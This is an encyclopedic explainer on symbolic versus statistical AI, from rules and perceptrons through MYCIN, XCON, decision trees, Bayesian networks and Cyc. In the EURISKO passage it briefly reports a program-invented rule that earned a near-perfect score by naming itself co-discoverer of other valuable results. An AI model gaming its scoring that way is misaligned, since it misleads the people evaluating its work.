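# Symbolic reasoning and statistical learning in AI: why logic-based methods lost ground and whether the two are really opposed

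## What logic-based AI and statistical learning are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do intellectual work that people normally do, and researchers have taken two main approaches. In logic-based AI, or symbolic AI, people write knowledge down as explicit statements and rules, and a program draws conclusions from them. In statistical learning, people gather examples, and a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model fits them. Logic-based AI led the field from the 1950s to the late 1980s. Nearly all the systems the public now calls AI, including chatbots, are built with statistical learning, mostly with a branch of it called deep learning. Researchers still disagree about why the field moved, and some doubt that the two approaches exclude each other.

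### Symbols, rules and search

A symbol is a pattern that stands for something else. In a shop's software, the string CUSTOMER-417 might stand for a particular person. The standard account of "stands for" comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). On their account, an expression (a structure built out of symbols) designates an object if a system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. CUSTOMER-417 therefore designates the customer if the software can use it to look up her orders or send her money.

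A rule is an if-then statement about symbols, and an inference engine is the part of a program that applies rules to facts. Suppose an engine has the fact that order 88 is 45 days old, and the rules that any order older than 30 days is closed and that nobody can cancel a closed order. It derives that order 88 is closed, adds this to its facts, applies the rules again and derives that nobody can cancel order 88. It stops when no rule produces a new fact.

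Search means trying out sequences of steps until one of them reaches a goal. For example, to measure four litres with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug, a program starts with both jugs empty, tries every legal move (fill, empty, pour across), then tries every move from each resulting position, and so on. Six moves are enough: fill the large jug, pour into the small one, empty the small one, pour the remaining two litres across, refill the large jug, and top up the small one. Newell and Simon held that stating any problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. The jugs allow at most 24 combinations of whole litres, so a program can try them all. Chess allows far too many positions for that, so a program needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which moves to look at first.

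### One task done both ways

A shop wants a program to decide whether a customer's message asks for a refund. A programmer working in the logic-based way might write three rules:

1. If the message contains "refund", it is about repayment.
2. If the message contains "money back", it is about repayment.
3. If the message is about repayment and does not contain "thanks", it asks for a refund.

For "I want my money back", the inference engine applies rule 2, records that the message is about repayment, then reaches the right answer by rule 3. For "Thanks, the refund arrived", the exception in rule 3 correctly blocks that rule. Anyone can read back the steps and see which rule produced an answer.

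Now a customer writes, "Thanks for your help. The lid is broken and I want a refund." The word "thanks" blocks rule 3, so the program classifies a plain request as not a request. The programmer can make the program ignore "thanks" whenever "want" appears, but that patch fails on "Thanks, I got the refund and want nothing else." Anyone who writes rules for messy input has this problem. The textbook chapter *What is deep learning* describes it for handwritten digits, where every odd new specimen needs another rule and the programmer has to work out how that rule interacts with all the earlier ones. Abrupt failure on slightly unfamiliar input is usually called brittleness.

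In the statistical approach, the programmer picks three words, "refund", "broken" and "thanks", and gives each a numerical weight, starting at zero. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the listed words it contains, and the program classifies the message as a request if the score is above zero. To learn the weights, the program goes through messages that a person has labelled. When it misses a request, it adds 1 to the weight of each listed word in the message. When it wrongly classifies a message as a request, it subtracts 1 from the weight of each listed word in it. When it is right, it changes nothing. This is essentially how the perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, worked.

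| Labelled message | Request? | Score | Weights afterwards (refund, broken, thanks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It came broken, I want a refund" | yes | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| "Thanks, the refund arrived" | no | 1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| "Please refund my order" | yes | 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| "Thanks, nothing was broken" | no | 0 | 1, 1, −1 |

On a second pass the scores are 2, 0, 1 and 0, all on the correct side, so the weights don't change. The polite complaint about the lid, which the rules failed on, now scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the program classifies it correctly even though nobody wrote a rule about polite complaints.

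The program is still easy to fool. "Thanks for replying, but I still want the refund" scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the program misses the request. More training will not help, because this message contains the same listed words as "Thanks, the refund arrived", so the two get equal scores whatever the weights are. Fixing this requires changing the list of features, the measured properties of the input on which the system bases its decision. Here the programmer chose them.

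A statistical model usually gives a probability rather than a yes or no. One common formula turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 2 becomes 88%, 1 becomes 73% and 0 becomes 50%. Proper training sets the weights so that these percentages match how often such messages are requests, but with only four examples the percentages mean very little.

### Neural networks and deep learning

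Sometimes no single weighted score can classify every message correctly, even with the right features. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a message reports a fault, and the program looks only for the words "broken" and "not". "It is broken" and "It does not heat" report faults, but "It is not broken" and "It is red" do not. Each word alone must raise the score above the threshold, yet the two together must leave it below. No weights can do this, because two weights that are each large enough to pass the threshold add up to an even higher score.

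A neural network solves this by putting simple units between the input and the answer. Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and n is their sum. The first unit outputs n. The second outputs n − 1, or zero if that is negative. The final score is the first unit's output minus twice the second's. One word gives 1 − 0 = 1, a fault. Both words give 2 − 2 = 0 and neither word gives 0, so in those cases there is no fault. The second unit detects when both words are present, a feature that was not in the input.

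The weights here can be chosen by hand, but in a real network a training procedure finds them. It starts with random weights, measures how far each output is from the correct one, works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats these measurements and adjustments many times. Deep learning applies this method to networks with many layers, now tens or even hundreds according to *What is deep learning*. Each layer recombines the outputs of the one below, so the network builds its own features. A large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, may have hundreds of billions of weights.

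### A hypothesis about intelligence

Logic-based AI was also a theory of the mind. Newell and Simon proposed, in their physical symbol system hypothesis, that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbol structures and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying them. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

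Newell and Simon offered their hypothesis, that a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. For sufficiency they pointed to programs, such as chess programs that had gone from legal play to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. For necessity they pointed to psychology, where researchers had people think aloud while solving problems and then built programs that reproduced the steps. They also counted it in their favour that rival theories of mind were too vague to test as programs, but within ten years psychologists and computer scientists had published working network models as an alternative. The necessity claim is easier to refute than the sufficiency claim, since a single intelligent machine without symbols would disprove it. Researchers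 still dispute whether today's neural networks are such machines or contain symbols after all.

The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed the approach "good old-fashioned AI" in the 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the approach's dominance had begun to wane by then, and that the phrase was meant to convey this. Haugeland summarized the approach's basic idea as the view that intelligence takes a large stock of facts and a flexible ability to reason from them.

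Haugeland thought logic-based AI had failed because it could not tell which facts were relevant, and used a 1960 example by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program must decide whether "pen" means a writing pen or a child's playpen. It can easily store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it has no way to tell that size is the fact that matters, and there are too many combinations of facts to try them all. If the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a writing pen. Haugeland called the results of a generation's work on this problem "never better than dismal", but knew of no proof that it was unsolvable in principle. His verdict applies to general intelligence, but a program for one narrow job can avoid the difficulty because the people who write its rules have already decided what is relevant.

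### Three changes, not one

AI is usually dated to 1956, when John McCarthy organised a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Neural networks are about as old, so the field did not move from an old method to a new one. In the 1980s companies bought heavily into expert systems, programs that run on rules written down from specialists. The best known are MYCIN (for infections) and XCON (for computer orders). Around 1990 researchers began to turn to statistical methods. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, attributes the turn to cost, because useful systems needed too many rules. Deep learning became the dominant approach from 2012.

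Part of the shift from logic-based AI to statistical learning was a move from logic to probability. A logical rule either applies or does not, whereas a statistical model can assign a conclusion a probability, such as 73%. Using probabilities does not require learning, since an expert can write them by hand, as they can rules.

Knowledge also came to be learned from data rather than written by hand. A programmer wrote the shop's three rules, while its three weights were learned from labelled messages. Learning does not require probability, because some programs learn plain if-then rules from data.

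The move from designed to learned features came last. Through the 1990s and 2000s, people mostly still chose the features a statistical system used, as the programmer chose "refund", "broken" and "thanks", and the system learned only how much weight to give each one. Deep networks then learned many of the features themselves. But people still build prior knowledge into a network's structure, as Goel (2021) observes in *Looking back, looking ahead*, for example so that it recognises an object wherever it appears in a picture.

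Logic had been losing ground for some twenty years when a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. The methods that neural networks then displaced, such as Bayesian networks (webs of linked probabilities) and support vector machines (which learn a boundary between classes), were also statistical. So saying that deep learning beat logic oversimplifies several decades of history.

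### How much ground logic lost

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) measured the decline of symbolic AI through citations. In February 2018 they searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic papers. Neural terms such as "neural network", "deep learning" and "perceptron" returned 106,278 papers, and symbolic terms such as "expert system", "knowledge representation", "theorem prover" and "Prolog" returned 65,522. For each period they counted the papers in each set that other papers cited, corrected for the size of the index, and took the ratio of the two counts. Across all years, the neural set is about 1.6 times the size of the symbolic one, even though symbolic work led for decades.

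The search terms for the neural family leave out Bayesian networks and support vector machines, so the measure largely misses the leading methods of the 1990s and 2000s. "Tree search" also counts as symbolic, even when a neural network guides the search.

Hao's count, which covers some of the gap, tracks words in the abstracts of 16,625 AI papers that researchers posted to an open online archive between 1993 and November 2018. Among the hundred most common words, those tied to knowledge-based systems, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", fell the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that rose the most. Hao places the move away from knowledge-based systems in the years up to the early 2000s. The archive holds only a fraction of the field's work, and nothing from before 1993. Both measures are also relative, so logic-based research could have stayed the same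 size, or even grown, while the rest of the field grew much faster.

### What needs explaining

For each method that lost its lead, we can ask whether it lacked computing power, data, money or something in its own design, and which parts of it survive in its successor. One common explanation is computing power, since deep networks became practical for most scientists only around 2010, as graphics processors spread. Another is data, because a method that learns from examples had little to learn from until large collections of them existed. Some people point instead to industry's priorities. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, note that private companies fund the science of neural networks, but they raise this as a conflict of interest, not as the cause of logic's decline. The opposing view is that the field adapted its earlier methods more than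 it dropped them, as when the Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search.

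## Expert systems: MYCIN, XCON and the cost of writing rules

Each expert system did one narrow job, so it avoided the problem of relevance that Haugeland described. In a careful test, MYCIN, a medical program, chose antibiotics as well as specialists did, but no hospital adopted it. XCON configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation for years, but it became harder to change as it grew.

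### MYCIN: reasoning backward from a hypothesis

Edward Shortliffe began MYCIN at Stanford University in 1972, working with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physician Stanley Cohen. The program advised doctors on drugs for severe bacterial infections. A laboratory can take days to identify a bacterium, and a very ill patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to prescribe on incomplete evidence. MYCIN had several hundred rules for this. One of them, slightly reworded, reads:

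*If* the patient has bacteria in the blood with no established infection elsewhere, *and* the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, *and* the organism probably entered through the gut, *then* there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is bacteroides.

The program worked through such rules backward. It started from the question of which organism was causing the infection and collected every rule whose "then" part bore on the answer. Whether the bacteroides rule applied depended on how the organism had entered the body, so the program looked for rules that could determine that, then for rules that could supply whatever those required. When no rule could supply an answer, it prompted the doctor for one. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, opens with instructions for answering these questions. Doctors could attach a number from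 1 to 10 to an answer they were unsure of, and could type WHY to see the rule behind a question.

The 0.7 in the rule is a certainty factor, a specialist's judgement of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The scale runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the conditions were uncertain, the program multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the lowest certainty among the conditions. If a doctor was only 0.8 sure about the gut, for example, bacteroides would get a certainty of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

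Several rules often pointed to the same organism. If one gave it a certainty of a and another a certainty of b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a). With 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule covers 60% of the distance to certainty, and the second covers half of what remains. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never passes 1. MYCIN combined the evidence against an organism in the same way and subtracted that total from the total in its favor.

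### The blinded test

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with doctors again because their earlier trial was unblinded, which could have allowed bias. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

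Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
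|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. On ten cases, that is too small a lead to call it better, but the result is enough to say that it prescribed at the specialists' level. It also used drugs sparingly. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed a pathogen, but the doctors used two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

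The top score of 65% looks low mainly because the judges disagreed. In one case four chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues thought more routine cases would have produced more agreement. The test also began from complete, well-ordered summaries, so it didn't show how well the program would work with a busy doctor typing in findings at a bedside.

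### Why hospitals did not use it

Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept MYCIN, what it would cost, how it would affect patients and who would be legally liable for its mistakes. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, much of it to re-enter facts already on the patient's paper chart. The program needed a large shared computer that few hospitals had. It covered only blood infections and meningitis, so a doctor had to suspect one of those before using it.

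Cheaper computers and electronic records would have removed some of these obstacles, but the rules would still have needed upkeep. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's good showing partly to constant revision, which had given it meningitis rules based on the latest journal articles and dosage advice newer than any textbook's. A hospital that installed the program would have needed people to go on revising it, work that Stanford's research team was doing with research money. Digital Equipment took on the cost of such work when it put its own system into daily use.

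### XCON: reasoning forward from an order

Digital Equipment Corporation let its customers choose almost freely among computer parts, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part went. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary programs. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took up the task with a rule-based program he called R1, which Digital later renamed XCON.

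XCON took a customer's order and produced a set of diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a working memory that held the parts on the order and whatever the program had put together so far. On each cycle, the engine found every rule whose conditions matched the contents of that memory, picked one and carried out its action. The action changed the memory, so a different set of rules matched on the next cycle. An order took around a thousand cycles. MYCIN could work backward because it had a limited list of possible causes of infection to consider, but nobody can list all the valid computer configurations in advance, so XCON started from the parts and worked forward.

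When two rules matched and one covered a more specific situation, the engine chose that one. It usually did not have to undo a step, because the rules held enough knowledge to get each placement right the first time. Circuit boards were an exception, because some sequences along the cable were better than others. The program tried the ideal sequence first, relaxed it in two stages if the boards did not fit, and added another box to the customer's order if they still did not fit.

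The prototype had about 250 rules and took one person only three months to build, according to McDermott's 1981 account, *The Formative Years*. In the autumn of 1979 Digital gave the program 50 recent orders and had six experts check the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them concerned details finer than those the human configurers normally settled. Digital began using the program in January 1980.

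The factories were a harder test. From May to December 1980 they reported problems with about 40% of orders, although people had expected the program to get at least 90% right. A fifth of the reports were misunderstandings and another fifth came from errors in the typed input, so the program's rules or parts data were at fault in roughly a quarter of all orders. McDermott concluded that after 50 orders the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

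### Getting the knowledge out of people

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work on expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. XCON's history shows why interviewing experts is so slow. When McDermott interviewed Digital's configurers, they could reliably describe the main stages of the job and their order. They also knew a great many details about which part could go where, but nobody had written much of this down, and they had no idea how much of it there was.

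The experts recalled the details only when XCON made a mistake. An expert would explain what was wrong with a faulty configuration and, while explaining, remember related situations, each of which needed another rule or two. After building the prototype, McDermott guessed that he had half the knowledge the job needed. Five months later the rule base had tripled, and special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts swore that they had told him everything about two of the subtasks, but they were wrong.

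An expert system needs a supply of real cases and people willing to go over its errors. This works as long as the job stays the same, but Digital's kept changing as the company released new parts and computers. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, judged maintenance to be probably the largest cost of such a system. The group that inherited XCON was mostly engineers without AI training, and they took about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, to learn to maintain it.

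| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special cases added with the experts |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | Complete rewrite in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | about 850 | Missing knowledge and new functions |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

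The last row comes from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). Half of 6,200 is 3,100 rules a year, or about twelve every working day. They reported that the system still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change.

Digital could afford this because XCON saved it money, though the amount seems uncertain. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a page of teaching notes from Middlesex University, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98% accuracy and savings of $25 million a year. Another common estimate is $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year. Even the lower figure would pay for a sizeable maintenance group, and Digital went on to build more systems around XCON. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) reviews a decade of work on a core group of them.

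### Why rules interfere with one another

People had promised that rules would be easy to maintain, because each one states a separate piece of knowledge and a programmer can add another without changing the rest. This was true of XCON for the first two years, when programmers added new functions, such as handling customers' special requirements, with almost no change to the existing rules.

But a rule's effect depends on which other rules exist. One of XCON's rules assigns an ordinary disk drive to a data channel only if no dual-port drive (one that connects to two channels) is still waiting, because those have to go first. If Digital brought out a new dual-port drive and nobody wrote a rule to place it, that drive and all the ordinary drives on the order would stay unplaced, even though the rule for ordinary drives was correct and unchanged. XCON ended a subtask when no other rule for it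 matched, so it would move on to the next one.

The preference for specific rules causes similar trouble, since a new special case overrides an older general rule without warning wherever both match. With 250 rules there are about 31,000 pairs that might affect each other, and with 6,200 there are over 19 million. XCON's division into subtasks rules out most of these, but anyone changing a rule has to know which pairs remain. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor) traced the difficulty to rules whose purpose is not specified, which makes them hard to understand and change safely. Outside Digital, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described the same worry about what else a new rule might affect. That program turned astronomers' proposals into detailed observing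 plans.

Rewriting helped for a while. When McDermott's team rebuilt the program in 1980, they cut about 150 rules by removing redundancy and finding more general rules, and he expected more such rewrites. By 1987 Digital was moving XCON to RIME, a new rule language it had designed for easier maintenance, but people still had to write and revise every rule.

### The market collapse was a separate event

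By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars on AI, mostly on in-house departments. At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) said that colleagues with more than about four years in the field were already deeply worried. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote in *Expert Systems* that the flamboyant terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert system" had helped raise unrealistic expectations.

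Lisp machines failed first. Companies such as Symbolics sold these expensive computers, which were built to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. In 1987 buyers found that ordinary workstations from Sun and others could run Lisp well for much less money, and a market worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. The collapse was an early sign of how much general-purpose hardware can affect which AI technologies succeed, but it is weak evidence about rule-based systems. XCON never depended on Lisp machines. In 1980 it needed about 15 minutes of processing per order on one of Digital's own computers, so a colleague of McDermott's rewrote part of its engine in a general programming language. Timing studies suggested that an order would take about a minute and a half once Digital had converted the rest.

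Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers with many processors working in parallel and logical inference as their basic operation. The project prompted rival programmes in the United States and Britain. By the time it ended in 1992, it had produced working machines, but ordinary processors had improved so fast that hardly anyone had a reason to buy the parallel machines. American military funding for AI had also shrunk by then.

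Both failures took money away from expert systems and damaged their reputation, and they probably sped up the decline. But neither explains why twelve of XCON's rules had to be changed each day. Even with free hardware and patient investors, Digital would have had to pay people to keep the rules up to date. Some researchers concluded that the programs needed far more hand-written knowledge, and Cyc, a project to write down common sense in logic, began in 1984 on that premise. Others looked for ways to reduce the amount of knowledge people had to write by hand.

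### Learning the rules from examples

In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan noted that interviewing experts yields a few rules per person per day, while a complex system may need hundreds or thousands. Experts who cannot state their rules can still give the right answer in a particular case, so Quinlan's program, ID3, derived the rules from a table of decided cases.

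Quinlan's example uses fourteen Saturday mornings, nine suitable for an outing and five not, each described by its outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. The program has to choose which of these four attributes to test first. It measures how mixed a group of mornings is by its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of suitable mornings. Entropy is 1 for an evenly split group, 0 for a uniform group, and 0.94 for the fourteen mornings.

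If the program splits the mornings by outlook, all four overcast ones are suitable, so that group has an uncertainty score of 0. The five sunny mornings (two suitable) and the five rainy ones (three suitable) score 0.97 each. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.69, which is 0.25 lower than before the split. Splitting by humidity lowers the score by 0.15, by wind 0.05 and by temperature 0.03. The program therefore splits by outlook first, then repeats the calculation within each group that is still mixed. The finished tree is equivalent to three rules: overcast mornings are suitable, sunny ones are suitable if the humidity is normal, and rainy ones are suitable if there is no wind.

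The method also worked on a harder problem, a chess endgame with 715 distinct combinations of features. Trees that the program built from a fifth of the cases correctly classified about 84% of the rest. The output is still a set of explicit rules that a person can read, so decision trees are evidence against the view that learning and symbolic methods are opposites. When the facts change, the user can collect new cases and run the program again instead of searching for the rules that are now wrong.

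Decision-tree learning did not replace a system like XCON, because a decision tree sorts cases into categories, while XCON configured a computer through a thousand dependent steps. People also still had to choose the attributes, and for the chess endgame that meant thinking hard about which features of a position matter. Choosing features was a smaller bottleneck than writing rules.

### From certainty factors to Bayesian networks

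MYCIN's arithmetic had a flaw that adding rules could only make worse. The formula a + b(1 − a) treats every rule as independent evidence, but evidence often overlaps. Suppose 10% of patients with some complaint have an infection, and fever occurs in 90% of the infected patients and 20% of the others. Of 1,000 patients, 90 with an infection and 180 without one have a fever, so a patient with a fever has a 90/270, or 33%, chance of having an infection.

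Now the doctor also finds a fast pulse. Suppose that 80% of feverish patients and 10% of the rest have a fast pulse, whether or not they are infected. The pulse is then only evidence of fever, which the doctor already knew about, so the probability of infection stays at 33%. A method that counts the pulse as independent evidence raises it to 60%. MYCIN's builders knew of the danger and advised rule writers to put related findings into a single rule, but following that advice requires knowing what all the other rules contain. In 1986 David Heckerman showed that the formula agrees with probability theory only if the pieces of evidence are independent both among the cases where the hypothesis is true and among those where it is false, a condition that real symptoms seldom meet.

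MYCIN still did well in its test. When William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded its certainty factors to much coarser scales, its choice of drugs seldom changed, which suggests that its performance came from the medical content of the rules. The arithmetic mattered more in a program for diagnosing lymph-node disease, where Heckerman found that ordinary Bayesian calculation did better than a method equivalent to certainty factors.

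Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the general solution in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). A Bayesian network draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, here from infection to fever and from fever to pulse. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Because there is no arrow from infection to pulse, pulse depends on infection only through fever, and the calculation gives 33% without special precautions. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables needs 1,048,575 numbers, but a network in which no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it needs at most 160.

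Pearl also explained why rules handle uncertainty badly. In logic, "if A then B" holds whatever else is known, so a programmer can treat each rule separately. The rule "if fever, then probably infection" can't be treated this way. If the patient was vaccinated the day before, the vaccination accounts for the fever and infection becomes less likely, although the rule and the fever are unchanged. A Bayesian network handles this because evidence for one cause of the fever changes the probability of the others, whereas separate rules need an exception for every such case.

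In early Bayesian networks, experts usually supplied both the arrows and the probabilities, so developers still had to interview them. But the probabilities could now be checked against data, and later programs estimated them from records of past cases. By then, researchers in speech recognition and translation were estimating probabilities directly from large collections of recordings and text.

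### Rule engines as ordinary software

Companies never stopped using rules. Engines that match if-then rules against facts, as XCON's did, are now a standard part of business software. They apply policies that people have already written down and want a program to follow exactly. The bottleneck of getting rules from experts hardly exists here, because a company that sets its own discount policy doesn't have to interview anyone to learn it.

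Configuration software became a commercial product. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, follows its development from rule-based programs such as XCON to configurators that work from a model of the product, and then to mainstream commercial packages. *Configuring success*, a Datamation trade-press article from around the end of the 1990s, describes a configurator as an engine that uses a company's product rules to check each order for missing or incompatible parts. XCON had done the same job for Digital, and by then a manufacturer could buy a configurator as one component of its order-processing system.

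## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense in logic

Douglas Lenat thought expert systems were fragile because they contained too little knowledge. He often described a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles, because he had reported reddish spots and none of its rules excluded cars as patients. In 1984 he left Stanford University to start Cyc (short for "encyclopedia") at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and he led it until he died in 2023. His team wrote down, in logic, facts too obvious for textbooks to include. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

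Lenat expected that once Cyc held enough hand-written common sense, it could understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading. He called this priming the knowledge pump.

### Discovery programs that ran out of ideas

The plan grew out of two earlier programs. AM, the Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project of 1976. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for making new ones. One rule was to try a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). It then moved on to trivial arithmetic and stopped when no task left on its list scored high enough to try.

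By Lenat's count, each interesting discovery used about 24 rules and each rule contributed to about 24 discoveries, so the number of discoveries was limited to about the number of rules. Lenat had written the rules, and they determined what the program counted as interesting. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Wolfram (2023) notes that a machine can easily generate endless true theorems, but that it is hard to tell which ones mathematicians will care about.

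AM's successor, EURISKO, could also invent and revise rules. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a tournament of the space-war game Traveller. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. EURISKO won, but Lenat had deleted bad rules and added good ones every morning, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. One rule EURISKO invented got a nearly perfect score by listing itself as a co-discoverer of whatever else turned out to be valuable. Eventually EURISKO also stopped making useful discoveries, because its rules for making rules were as limited as AM's rules for making concepts.

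People do not run out of ideas like this, and Lenat thought it was because they can borrow from distant subjects, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an enemy to surround. A program would need very broad knowledge to do the same.

### An assertion, a context and a question

Cyc's knowledge consists of assertions in a logical language called CycL. In slightly simplified notation, one of them is:

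`(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`

`?X` is a variable, so the assertion means that all humans are mortal. Most assertions are true only by default. For instance, animals have one head, but an engineer can add an exception for two-headed calves, and then exceptions to that exception.

Each assertion also belongs to a context, which Cyc's engineers call a microtheory. "Ronald Reagan is president" is true in a context for the United States in 1985 but not in one for 1995. Asked for examples of Jedi, Cyc returns several in the Star Wars context and none in the real-world context. Without contexts, these answers would contradict each other. When a new assertion clashed with an old one, a software tool alerted the engineer, who usually found that each was true in a different context.

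Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a question that Cyc's kind of reasoning can answer. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of neural networks.) A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The engine assumes the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and combines this with the situation and six common-sense rules:

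1. A daughter is a child and people love their children, so the person loves the girl.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that the girl walked.
3. She had never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

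The last line contradicts the assumption, so the engine rejects the assumption and answers yes. If the user asks why, the program can print the whole chain.

Lenat and Marcus call this an argument and not a proof, because rules such as "people love their children" have exceptions. They concede that long chains of such rules can go wrong. If every step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, a chain of a hundred steps would be right only 37% of the time, and Cyc often produced arguments of that length. Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose among them, whereas a Bayesian network would compute probabilities. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so for a Spaniard in Vitoria Cyc prefers the more specific argument, which favors Basque. XCON's engine also preferred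 the more specific rule.

### Expressive, fast and complete

No such system can combine a language that can state anything people say with an engine that is both fast and complete, meaning that it finds every conclusion that follows. First-order logic, which has variables and the words "all" and "some", has complete engines. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always tell whether a conclusion follows in this logic, so an engine that looks for a proof where none exists may run for ever. CycL also allows statements about properties and about other statements, as in "Jane believes that Iran plans to...". Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no engine for a logic that strong can be complete.

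Inference can be slow even in much less expressive languages. In 1984 Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque studied a small language for describing classes of things, and asked how long a program needs to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the smallest version of the language, the time grows only with the square of the length of the descriptions. Adding one construction, which lets a description pick out some of a person's children, such as those who have a pet, made the task co-NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

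If all of Ann's children who have a pet are happy, and all of her children whose pets are all dogs are happy, then all of Ann's children are happy. The second condition includes children with no pets, because they have no pet that isn't a dog. To reach the conclusion, a program has to establish that the two conditions together cover every child. Ten overlapping pairs of this kind can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of cases, and each further pair doubles the number.

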